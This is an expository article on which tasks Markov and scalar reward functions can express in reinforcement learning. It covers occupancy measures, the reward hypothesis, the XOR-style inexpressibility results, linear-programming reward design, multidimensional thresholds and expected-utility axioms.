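# What Markov and scalar rewards can and cannot express

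## What a reward function is asked to express

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the average total reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games, robots that walk and, in a somewhat different form, language models whose answers people prefer. In each case someone first has to translate the task into a reward function, the rule that assigns the numbers. Whether this is always possible is largely a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what kind of reward function the designer may use and what counts as a successful translation.

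### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a start state, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. An MDP without its reward function is called an environment. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

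A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks one action in a given state, and stationary if the rule looks only at the current state and never changes. Running a policy produces a trajectory, one complete sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the return of that trajectory is

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

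Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its expected return, and an ordinary learner ranks policies by this value.

A very small environment shows most of the difficulties. It simplifies one that *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses in its proofs. The agent starts in state $s_0$ and takes action $a_1$ or $a_2$. Either action moves it to state $s_1$, where it again takes $a_1$ or $a_2$, and then the episode ends. A reward function here consists of four numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the actions in $s_0$ and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the actions in $s_1$. There are four deterministic policies, with subscripts giving the action in each state, so $\pi_{12}$ takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_2$ in $s_1$.

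| Policy | Return | Return if $x_1=2$, $x_2=0$, $y_1=1$, $y_2=0$, $\gamma=0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\pi_{11}$ | $x_1 + \gamma y_1$ | 2.9 |
| $\pi_{12}$ | $x_1 + \gamma y_2$ | 2.0 |
| $\pi_{21}$ | $x_2 + \gamma y_1$ | 0.9 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | $x_2 + \gamma y_2$ | 0 |

If the agent went back to $s_0$ and kept alternating forever, all four returns would grow by the same factor, $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, so their ranking would stay the same.

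### Value is linear in the occupancy measure

The table has a structure that holds in every MDP. Define the occupancy measure of a policy as the discounted expected number of times it takes each action in each state:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

To get the policy's value, take the expected reward at each step, discount it, and add up. The reward for a given state and action is the same number whenever the pair occurs, so it comes outside the sum over time, and what remains inside is the occupancy measure:

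$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a) = R \cdot \rho_\pi.$$

A policy's value is the inner product of two lists of numbers, the reward and the policy's occupancy measure. With the state-action pairs in the order $(s_0,a_1), (s_0,a_2), (s_1,a_1), (s_1,a_2)$, the reward in the example is $(x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2)$. The occupancy measure of $\pi_{11}$ is $(1, 0, \gamma, 0)$ and that of $\pi_{22}$ is $(0, 1, 0, \gamma)$. Their inner products with the reward are the values in the table.

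*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats the evaluation of a policy as two steps in its proofs. First the environment maps each policy to a point, its occupancy measure, and then the reward function ranks these points by how far they lie in one direction. The designer controls only the direction. Value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so a policy whose occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others must have a value halfway between theirs. Most of the impossibility results discussed below depend on this linearity.

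A policy that tosses a fair coin in each state shows how tight the constraint is. Its occupancy measure, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac\gamma2, \tfrac\gamma2)$, is the midpoint between those of $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$, and also between those of $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$. Its value must therefore equal the average value of each pair, which is 1.45 in both cases with the numbers in the table.

For stationary policies, the occupancy measure loses no information about behavior. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that two such policies have the same occupancy measure if and only if they produce the same lottery, or probability distribution, over trajectories. So for these policies, the loss comes from ranking occupancy measures linearly, not from describing policies by their occupancy measures.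 For policies with memory, the occupancy measure can lose information. Suppose one agent tosses a coin at the start and then repeats the chosen action, while another tosses a coin at the start and then switches. They never produce the same trajectory, yet both have the occupancy measure of the coin-tosser above, so every reward function of the form $R(s,a)$ gives them the same value.

### Two restrictions that are easy to confuse

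The standard setup limits the designer in two ways. The Markov restriction requires the reward at each step to depend only on the current state and action (or on the transition to the next state), not on earlier history. The scalar restriction requires the reward to be a single real number, so every comparison between policies depends on a single expected value for each. A task can conflict with either restriction alone.

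In a DeepMind blog post about the same paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) illustrate the Markov restriction with the task of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the agent was already heading, and its position on the grid doesn't record that. The counterpart in the two-state example is "use each action once". A single number per step can express this task if the number may depend on history. The reward is then 1 at the second step when the action differs from the first, and 0 otherwise. The designer can also write the previous action into the state, which splits $s_1$ into two states and makes the same reward Markov. Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends on how the state is described.

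*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a principled reason for restricting rewards to Markov ones. If the present state holds everything relevant to predicting the future, it is reasonable to suppose that it also holds everything needed to compare possible futures. Abel and colleagues give practical reasons. Markov rewards are standard in the field, and the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length, which makes a reward defined on histories a poor target for learning. They also point out that changing the state description changes the problem under study. In the two-state example, splitting $s_1$ increases the number of deterministic policies from four to eight.

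The scalar restriction causes a different kind of problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and, separately, problems that maximise one expected return while keeping another above a set level. The following example combines the two, using invented numbers. The taxi should earn as much as possible while averaging at most one accident per thousand trips. A brisk driving style earns 30 a trip with 1.5 accidents per thousand, and a gentle style earns 20 with 1. The gentle style is better because the brisk one breaks the limit. Now suppose that both plans use a very slow style, which earns 10 a trip with no accidents, for half of their trips. The brisk and slow mix earns an average of 20 a trip with 0.75 accidents per thousand, and the gentle and slow mix earns 15 with 0.5.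 Both mixes meet the limit, so the one with brisk driving is better.

Ranking options by the expected value of a single number can't produce that reversal, because adding the same half to both sides doesn't change the sign of the difference between them. Memory doesn't help either, because the limit applies to an average over trips, which the history of any one trip doesn't contain.

### Three meanings of "express"

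A single reward value, such as 7, has no meaning on its own, because doubling every reward in an MDP doubles the value of every policy without changing how the policies rank. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, therefore compare reward to a notation whose meaning is the preference over behaviour that it induces. On this view, a reward function expresses a task if the values it gives to policies match what the task requires. This definition doesn't specify what form the requirement takes, and the literature uses at least three.

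The least demanding requirement is that one chosen policy be optimal. Skalse and Abate note that a reward function can achieve this for any deterministic stationary policy. It gives reward 0 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 when it takes any other. The chosen policy then has a return of 0, and any policy that departs from it in a state it reaches has a negative return. For $\pi_{21}$ in the two-state example, the four returns become 0 for $\pi_{21}$, −1 for $\pi_{11}$, $-\gamma$ for $\pi_{22}$ and $-1-\gamma$ for $\pi_{12}$. Some stochastic policies can't be singled out in this way. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal then so is each of the three moves.

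The ease of the construction also makes this meaning unsatisfying. To write the reward down, the designer must already know the right action in every state, so there is nothing left to learn. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that if a goal is defined by behaviour, the agent's only remaining computation is to carry out the policy that defined it.

A stronger demand is that a given set of policies have the highest values. Abel and colleagues call this a set of acceptable policies and distinguish two versions. In the strict version, all acceptable policies tie for the highest value and every other policy has a lower value. In the looser version, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Suppose that every policy except $\pi_{22}$ is acceptable. The rewards in the table above satisfy the looser version, since $\pi_{22}$ has the lowest value,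 0. No choice of rewards satisfies the strict version, because a tie between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{12}$ forces $y_1 = y_2$, a tie between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$ forces $x_1 = x_2$, and then $\pi_{22}$ ties with the rest.

The most demanding of the three requires the reward to reproduce a whole ordering of policies, from best to worst. In the toy environment, four policies allow twenty-four strict rankings, but Markov rewards can produce only eight of them, because the policy that differs from the best one in both states always ranks last. Abel and colleagues order only deterministic policies and allow the order to be partial, while Skalse and Abate require a complete order over all stationary policies, including stochastic ones.

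### Why ask for the whole ordering?

Most of the negative results use the third meaning, so their importance depends largely on whether it is a reasonable requirement. The main argument for it is that training rarely reaches the optimum. Skalse and Abate give the example of robotics, where finding the globally best policy is typically not feasible. The designer gets whichever imperfect policy the algorithm arrives at, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly as well. Subramani and colleagues adopt the same definition for much the same reason. When the optimum is out of reach, they argue, a reward that orders policies correctly is more likely to give a useful training signal than one that only makes the right policy optimal.

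In the two-state example, the rewards in the table rank $\pi_{11}$ first and $\pi_{12}$ second. If the two rewards are swapped, so that $x_1 = 1$ and $y_1 = 2$, then $\pi_{11}$ still comes first, with 2.8, but $\pi_{21}$ comes second, with 1.8 against 1.0 for $\pi_{12}$. Under the first meaning of "express", both reward functions express the task "be $\pi_{11}$" equally well. But if $a_2$ is harmless in $s_1$ and dangerous in $s_0$, the choice of reward function matters a lot to a designer whose learner settles on the second-best policy.

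Another argument does not depend on training. Abel and colleagues consider a textbook grid with one goal square and one square on fire, where the task is usually described as reaching the goal as quickly as possible. That description identifies the best behaviour but doesn't rank the rest. An agent that walks straight into the fire and an agent that never leaves the start square both fail, but most people would want to call the first failure much worse.

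How a reward ranks suboptimal policies matters more in large problems, where the final policy is itself suboptimal. It matters less in small finite environments, because people deploy only the final policy, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, provably converges to an optimal policy there.

Still, the reply is right that the third meaning is too strict. A complete ordering includes comparisons between policies that no training run would produce, and a reward fails the test if it gets even one of those wrong. A reward that misorders two nearly equivalent policies also fails just as fully as one that ranks a disaster above a success. Skalse and Abate list as an open problem how much a designer could lose by approximating an inexpressible task with a Markov reward. A designer plausibly needs only the right order among the policies that training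 might stop at, which is closer to the looser version of the acceptable set. So a proof that no reward reproduces some ordering matters less than it seems to if a reward exists that gets the top of the ordering right.

### The reward hypothesis

These distinctions bear on the reward hypothesis, which has influenced the field for two decades. It holds that everything "we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as" maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed it in 2004, and Michael Littman gave an account of it in 2017. Bowling and colleagues explain its apparent importance using AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On that definition, if all goals are reward maximisation, then solving reinforcement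 learning is sufficient for building AI.

The wording of the reward hypothesis includes the scalar restriction and the expectation, but not the Markov restriction. Without the Markov restriction, the hypothesis is trivially true for a large class of goals. If a person's preferences over histories satisfy the classical axioms of expected utility, some utility function $u$ represents them. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the hypothesis holds. But Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward generally requires complete memory of everything that has happened. That is hard to reconcile with the word "received", because an agent can't in general compute the reward from what it has just observed.

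Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as a goal. Abel and colleagues start from rankings of policies in a fixed environment, while Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories of experience and let the environment determine which histories are possible. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches produce identical histories, so preferences over histories cannot rank one above the other. Rankings of policies can include such a preference, but no reward expresses it.

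The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences satisfy the hypothesis, rather than affirming or refuting it. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the hypothesis was meant as a way to organise thinking about goals, much like the expected utility hypothesis before it, and never as dogma. The same paper points out that a scalar reward implicitly excludes some goals, such as one with two parts that the designer considers impossible to compare.

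### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment. This claim is about where abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence come from, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a designer can write down as a reward. Someone could accept the later claim and reject the reward hypothesis. A squirrel that maximised one simple number might need perception and memory to do it, even if many other goals could not be expressed as a single number.

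In the best-known reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept reward maximisation as a basis for intelligence but object to the reward being a scalar. Silver and colleagues had written that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a weighted sum cannot reach every optimal trade-off between objectives, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order, in which a second criterion matters only when options tie exactly on the first. They would give the agent a vector of rewards, one for each objective.

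Those points concern expressive power and belong with the mathematics of the reward hypothesis. Their other arguments are about biology and safety. They argue that animals have no single primary objective. Evolution may select for reproduction alone, but the organism it produces has separate drives tied to hunger, thirst, pain and company, which operate on different time scales. They also argue that even if a scalar reward could produce a general intelligence, building one that way would carry unacceptable risks. They agree with Silver and his co-authors that a scalar reward could be enough for acquiring knowledge and for imitation.

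The two papers also disagree about which formulation is the general one. Silver and his colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases, whose solutions don't usually carry over to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also work for scalars, but not the reverse. They are right about what each formulation can express. This is a weaker objection to the original thesis, though, because an agent could acquire perception and language by maximising one number even if that number left out much of what anyone might want from the agent.

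## Sets and orderings of policies that no Markov reward captures

The reward hypothesis doesn't define "goal", so it is hard to test. Abel and colleagues made it testable by defining "task" and then asking whether a Markov reward can always express one. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) state the resulting claim that, for any task and any environment, some reward function realises the task in that environment. This claim is false for Markov rewards, and an environment with two states and two actions is enough to refute it.

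### Three kinds of task

The simplest kind of task is the set of acceptable policies described above, which divides deterministic policies into good and bad. The second kind, a partial order on policies, can have more levels, such as excellent, passable and forbidden, and can leave some pairs uncompared. The third kind, a partial order on trajectories, ranks single runs of a fixed length instead of policies. For example, a designer can ask the agent to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point in under twenty.

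A reward realises a set or an order of policies if the policies' values from the start state match it. A reward realises an order on trajectories if the discounted returns of the individual runs match that order. When the environment is random, a policy's value can differ from the return of any one run, because the value is an average over all the runs the policy could produce.

For sets of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues distinguish "equal" realisation, where all the acceptable policies must tie, from the looser "range" realisation, where they need not. Any reward that satisfies the equal version also satisfies the range version. Abel and colleagues treat the equal version as standard because it is a partial order with two levels.

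Their Theorem 4.1 shows that each of the three kinds of task includes at least one, in some environment, that no Markov reward function realises. Abel and Ho restate this informally as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of policies, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, a deterministic policy is a choice of one action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others can express any set of policies.

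### The "use each action once" task

In the two-state environment of the previous section, suppose that the acceptable policies are $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, which use each action once. Abel and colleagues compare this task to the exclusive-or (XOR) function in logic, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Adding up the returns from the earlier table gives

$$J(\pi_{12}) + J(\pi_{21}) = x_1 + x_2 + \gamma(y_1 + y_2) = J(\pi_{11}) + J(\pi_{22}).$$

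If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of the four rewards works, even under the looser version.

The same equation covers the other two kinds of task. The set is already a partial order with two levels. Nothing in this environment is random, so each policy produces exactly one two-step trajectory, and a reward can't rank the two mixed trajectories above the two uniform ones either.

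Letting the designer choose the discount factor doesn't help, because the equation holds for every $\gamma$. Abel and colleagues add that the task stays inexpressible even if the designer can choose the transition probabilities. They don't explain why, but it follows from the reasoning behind the policy improvement theorem, a standard result about MDPs. If one policy is at least as good as another, the weaker policy can copy the stronger one's action in some state without losing value. Since $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ differ in both states, copying one action turns either of them into $\pi_{11}$ or $\pi_{22}$, so one of the unacceptable policies is at least as good as one of the acceptable ones.

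A scalar reward can express this task if it also depends on the previous action, so the obstacle is the Markov restriction. The preference satisfies the classical axioms of expected utility and fails only a further condition that makes utility add up step by step.

### Unreachable states and straight lines

In another of the paper's examples, the environment has two states, the agent never reaches $s_1$, and only $\pi_{21}$ is acceptable. This policy differs from $\pi_{22}$ only in $s_1$, so no reward can separate the two, not even one that depends on the whole history. A designer seems to lose nothing here, because nobody could tell the two policies apart by watching them. This example is therefore much weaker evidence against Markov rewards than the XOR example.

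The third example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The state is the agent's position, and the acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down". Suppose first that the agent may start in any square. If all four policies are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every square, so a policy that turns at each step is also optimal. Therefore, no Markov reward can make the four policies better than all the others.

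If the agent always starts from the same square in the middle of the grid, its position shows which way it set off, because the four straight paths out of that square never meet again. A reward of 0 for continuing along a path and −1 for turning then makes the straight runs the only best ones. The set of four policies is still formally inexpressible, but only because policies can differ on squares the agent doesn't visit. For example, a policy that goes right along the starting row and turns everywhere else ties with "always right". Fixing the starting square doesn't help with the task of going all the way round the grid in either direction, since both routes pass through the same squares.

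### Which sets of policies can be optimal

For the strict version, Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if each state can be given a non-empty list of allowed actions so that the set consists of all the policies, including randomised ones, that use only allowed actions.

One half of the proof extends the earlier construction for a single policy by giving a reward of 0 for every allowed action and −1 for all others. The other half uses the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy may use any action with the highest $Q^*$ in its state, and $Q^*$ doesn't depend on which optimal policy the agent follows. So the allowed actions in one state can't depend on what the agent chooses in another. The proof counts a policy as optimal only if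 it is optimal from every state. If only the value from the start state matters, as in the definitions of Abel and colleagues, the lists of allowed actions don't restrict what a policy would do in states it never reaches.

In the two-state example, each state has three possible lists ($a_1$ alone, $a_2$ alone, or both), so nine sets of policies can be optimal. The four deterministic policies form fifteen non-empty sets, so six are inexpressible in the strict sense.

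| Acceptable policies | Number of such sets | Expressible, strict version | Expressible, looser version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One policy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two that differ in one state | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two that differ in both states | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three policies | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 13 |

Whichever policy is left out, a Markov reward can capture the other three as the acceptable set under the looser version but not under the strict one, as in the earlier example where only $\pi_{22}$ was unacceptable.

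In larger environments, optimal sets make up a tiny fraction of all possible sets. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, which can form about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ non-empty sets. Each state has seven possible lists of allowed actions, so at most $7^4 = 2{,}401$ of those sets can be optimal.

A similar result holds without discounting. Ortner, in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, proves it for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. The proof covers environments where, under any given policy, the agent ends up in the same recurring group of states wherever it starts. In such an environment, the agent can follow a different optimal policy at every visit to a state and still earn the optimal average.

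### Randomised policies

The description of optimal sets extends the earlier point about rock, paper and scissors to every MDP. If a randomised policy is optimal from every state, so is every deterministic policy that picks, in each state, one of the actions the randomised policy uses there.

A reward that depends on history still can't express a preference for a mixture of policies over each of its parts, because the mixture's expected value is still the average of the values of its parts. The failure therefore comes from restricting rewards to scalars. Such a preference violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, whereas the preferences in the XOR task don't.

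How much this result matters depends on why the designer wants randomness. In the actual game, people randomise because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. An MDP has no such opponent, because its transition probabilities don't depend on the agent's policy, so random play has no advantage within the model for a reward to capture. The result matters more for a problem like a security patrol, where the designer wants a route that outsiders can't predict but the model doesn't include those outsiders.

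### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

For a given task in a known environment, a designer doesn't have to search for a counterexample by hand. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so each requirement of the form "this policy must beat that one" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can then find suitable rewards if there are any. For a set of acceptable policies in the strict sense, Abel and colleagues proceed as follows:

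1. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least a margin $\epsilon$.
4. Find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. (They need fixed bounds, since otherwise doubling the rewards would double the margin.) If the largest $\epsilon$ is above 0, output the rewards. If not, report that no reward exists.

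In the XOR task, the fringe consists of $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$. Each must be worth at least $\epsilon$ less than the acceptable policies, so their values must sum to at least $2\epsilon$ less than those of the acceptable pair. But the two sums are always equal, so $\epsilon$ can't be positive, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

Checking only the fringe is enough because a series of single-state changes, none of which lowers the value, leads from any policy to an optimal one. Suppose the rewards found in step 4 made some unacceptable policy optimal. A series of such changes leading to it from an acceptable policy would have to include a change from an acceptable policy to a fringe policy. That change would lower the value, which is a contradiction, so every optimal policy is acceptable. The series from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one must therefore include a fringe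 policy. The unacceptable policy is no better than that fringe policy, so it is worse than every acceptable one.

This shortcut saves a great deal of work. With ten states and three actions there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but if only one of them is acceptable, the fringe contains just twenty. In general an acceptable policy has $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. (The paper's own bound leaves out the number of states, but the total remains manageable either way.)

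The linear program for partial orders is more direct, with one constraint for each comparison. In all three cases the running time is polynomial in the size of the input. But the input includes the task, and a complete ranking of the policies in the ten-state example has 59,049 entries. Abel and colleagues estimate that the linear program for a policy order takes time proportional to the cube of the number of constraints. So the method is efficient for tasks that a designer can state briefly, but much less efficient for full orderings in large environments. It also needs the transition probabilities, which people who use reinforcement learning often don't know.

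The rewards also have to be free to take any real value. Designers often prefer a few round numbers, such as 0 and 1, and under that restriction the problem for policy orders is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the large class called NP, which includes many well-known scheduling and logic problems. Abel and colleagues prove this by encoding a logic puzzle as a reward-design problem. In outline:

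- The agent makes a single choice, and each action leads at random to one of several final states with reward 0 or 1. An action's value is the average of the rewards it may lead to.
- Each true-or-false variable in the puzzle has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to either with equal probability. The task ranks this action strictly between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1, so exactly one of the two states must have reward 1.
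- Each clause in the puzzle, such as "A or B or C", has an action that leads to one of the three corresponding states. The task ranks it above the action worth 0, so at least one of the three must have reward 1.

Finding the rewards is then the same as solving the puzzle. The encoding fails if rewards can be any real number, because a variable's two states could both have reward 0.5.

When the algorithm finds that no Markov reward captures a task, the state description may lack information the task needs, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*. In the XOR example, the missing information is the previous action.

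### How often random tasks are inexpressible

To see whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. The environments had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, except when the experiment varied one of these features. For each data point, they drew 200 sets and recorded the share that a Markov reward could express.

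In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. They could express more sets under the looser version than under the strict one, and the share they could express fell as the sets grew larger. The most striking trend was that this share also fell as the acceptable policies in a set differed more from one another. To control this difference, the researchers started from one random policy and built each further policy by tossing a weighted coin in every state and replacing the action there with a random one if the coin came up heads. A higher chance of heads made the policies differ more.

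This trend arises, at least in the strict version, because allowed actions can be combined freely across states. If two optimal policies visit the same states and disagree in three of them, then all eight combinations of their actions in those states are optimal. A set that contains only the two original policies therefore can't be the optimal set.

Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to specially constructed cases, though they warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Their conclusion holds for random sets of policies, but few designers would ask for a random set, and the tasks people do want tend to have more structure. Some of these tasks, such as "never enter these squares", fit the free-choice rule, while others, such as "keep going the way you started", don't. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how often designers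 will want a task that no Markov reward can express.

A second experiment tested whether Q-learning, a standard algorithm, could learn from a reward computed by the linear program. It used the textbook grid with one goal square and one square on fire. With probability 0.35, the agent slipped and moved at right angles to its chosen direction. The acceptable set contained two extremely cautious policies, which chose a safe sideways action next to the fire and relied on slips to make progress. For comparison, the researchers also trained Q-learning on the usual reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. They did 50 runs with each reward, and each run lasted 250 episodes of ten steps.

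After each episode, the researchers measured how closely the learned policy matched the nearest acceptable one in the squares it would visit. Q-learning soon found an acceptable policy with the computed reward, but with the usual reward it learned more slowly and settled slightly below a perfect match. The experiment shows that rewards from the linear program can be practical to learn from, which the proof alone doesn't guarantee. It isn't evidence that the computed reward is better in general, and the researchers don't present it as such. The usual reward favours a less cautious route, and the computed reward already contains detailed knowledge of the policies the agent was supposed to find.

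### Several rewards with thresholds

Another test for whether a reward exists uses geometry, and it also applies when designers are willing to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) starts from a finite list of good policies and a finite list of bad ones. The lists may include randomised policies and don't have to cover every policy. Each policy corresponds to a point, its occupancy measure. The convex hull of a group of points is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle.

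For a single Markov reward, Miura requires a threshold that every good policy meets and every bad policy misses. This corresponds to the looser version of expressing a set, because the good policies needn't tie. Such a reward exists if and only if the convex hulls of the good points and of the bad points don't overlap. In the XOR task, the hulls are two line segments, one from $\pi_{12}$ to $\pi_{21}$ and one from $\pi_{11}$ to $\pi_{22}$. They cross at the occupancy measure of the coin-tosser from the previous section, so no such reward exists. If $\pi_{22}$ is the only bad policy, its point lies outside the triangle formed by the other three, so a suitable reward exists.

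Miura then allows several Markov rewards, each with its own threshold, and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets all of them. This weakens the condition on the task. A solution exists if and only if no bad point lies inside the convex hull of the good points, and it never needs more rewards than there are bad policies. The idea of the proof is to choose, for each bad policy, a reward and a threshold that the bad policy misses and every good policy meets. One threshold often excludes several bad policies.

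The occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the region formed by all policies' occupancy measures, and a corner is never an average of other points in the region. Any set of deterministic policies therefore meets the condition and is expressible, unless a good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one, as in the case of the unreachable state.

Two Markov rewards are enough to express the XOR task. Miura uses the version in which the agent alternates between the two states forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The discounted number of times each policy uses $a_2$ is then 0 for $\pi_{11}$, about 4.7 for $\pi_{12}$, about 5.3 for $\pi_{21}$ and 10 for $\pi_{22}$. The first reward gives 1 for each use of $a_2$, and its discounted total must be at least 2, which excludes $\pi_{11}$. The second gives −1 for each use, and its discounted total must be at least −8, which excludes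 $\pi_{22}$. A designer can therefore express this task by dropping the scalar restriction, without giving the reward any memory.

This solution has two drawbacks. An ordinary learner maximises one number, so it can't use a pair of thresholds directly. Policies that the designer may not want can also meet the thresholds. The coin-tosser's expected discounted count of $a_2$ is 5, well within the limits, but on any one pass through the two states it has only an even chance of using each action once. Adding it to the list of bad policies makes the task impossible for any number of Markov rewards with thresholds, because its occupancy measure lies exactly halfway between those of the two good policies. A single reward that also depends on the previous action can separate the coin-tosser from the good policies. If the reward is 1 whenever the agent completes a pass having used each action once,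 the coin-tosser's expected return is half that of $\pi_{12}$ or $\pi_{21}$.

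## The axioms a preference must satisfy to become a reward

A designer can use the linear program described above to check whether a Markov reward exists for one task in one known environment, but not to learn what expressible tasks have in common. Bowling and colleagues give a general account that starts from preferences over what happens to the agent instead of rankings of policies. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility, which correspond to the scalar restriction, and the fifth corresponds to the Markov restriction.

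### Preferences over lotteries

A history is a finite sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and the action the agent takes in response. When the environment or the policy is random, following the policy means playing a lottery over histories. The notation $A \succsim B$ means lottery $A$ is at least as good as lottery $B$, and $A \sim B$ means they are equally good. The mixture $pA + (1-p)B$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise.

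Preferences over lotteries carry more information than a ranking of certain outcomes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that ranking $x$ above $y$ above $z$ doesn't settle whether $y$ is better than an even chance of $x$ or $z$. That depends on how much better $x$ is than $y$, which choices between lotteries reveal.

Bowling and colleagues rank policies by the lotteries they produce over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good at every history length beyond some point. This definition works for tasks that never end. A policy can trail for the first thousand steps and still be better if it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead.

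### The four classical axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out these axioms in the 1940s. The examples, from Bowling and colleagues, involve a person who likes an apple, a banana and some chocolate, in that order.

1. *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. The person could have been indifferent between the apple and the banana, but can't decline to compare them.
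2. *Transitivity*: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. Since the apple beats the banana and the banana beats the chocolate, the apple must beat the chocolate.
3. *Independence*: for any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$. Take two coins with the same bias. Heads wins an apple on one and a banana on the other, and tails wins chocolate on both. The person must prefer the first coin, however rarely the coins land heads.
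4. *Continuity*: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some $p$ makes $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. There must be a bias at which the person is indifferent between a banana for certain and a coin that wins an apple on heads and chocolate on tails.

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ over histories such that $A \succsim B$ exactly when the expected utility of $A$ is at least that of $B$. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

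The usual proof constructs the utility function. Give the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. By continuity, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana. If that gamble has a 0.6 chance of an apple, the banana gets a utility of 0.6. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of a banana or chocolate. By independence, the person can replace the banana with its equivalent gamble without changing how good the lottery is, which leaves a 0.3 chance of an apple and otherwise chocolate. The lottery's utility is therefore 0.3, the average of 0.6 and 0. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and a larger chance of the best is better.

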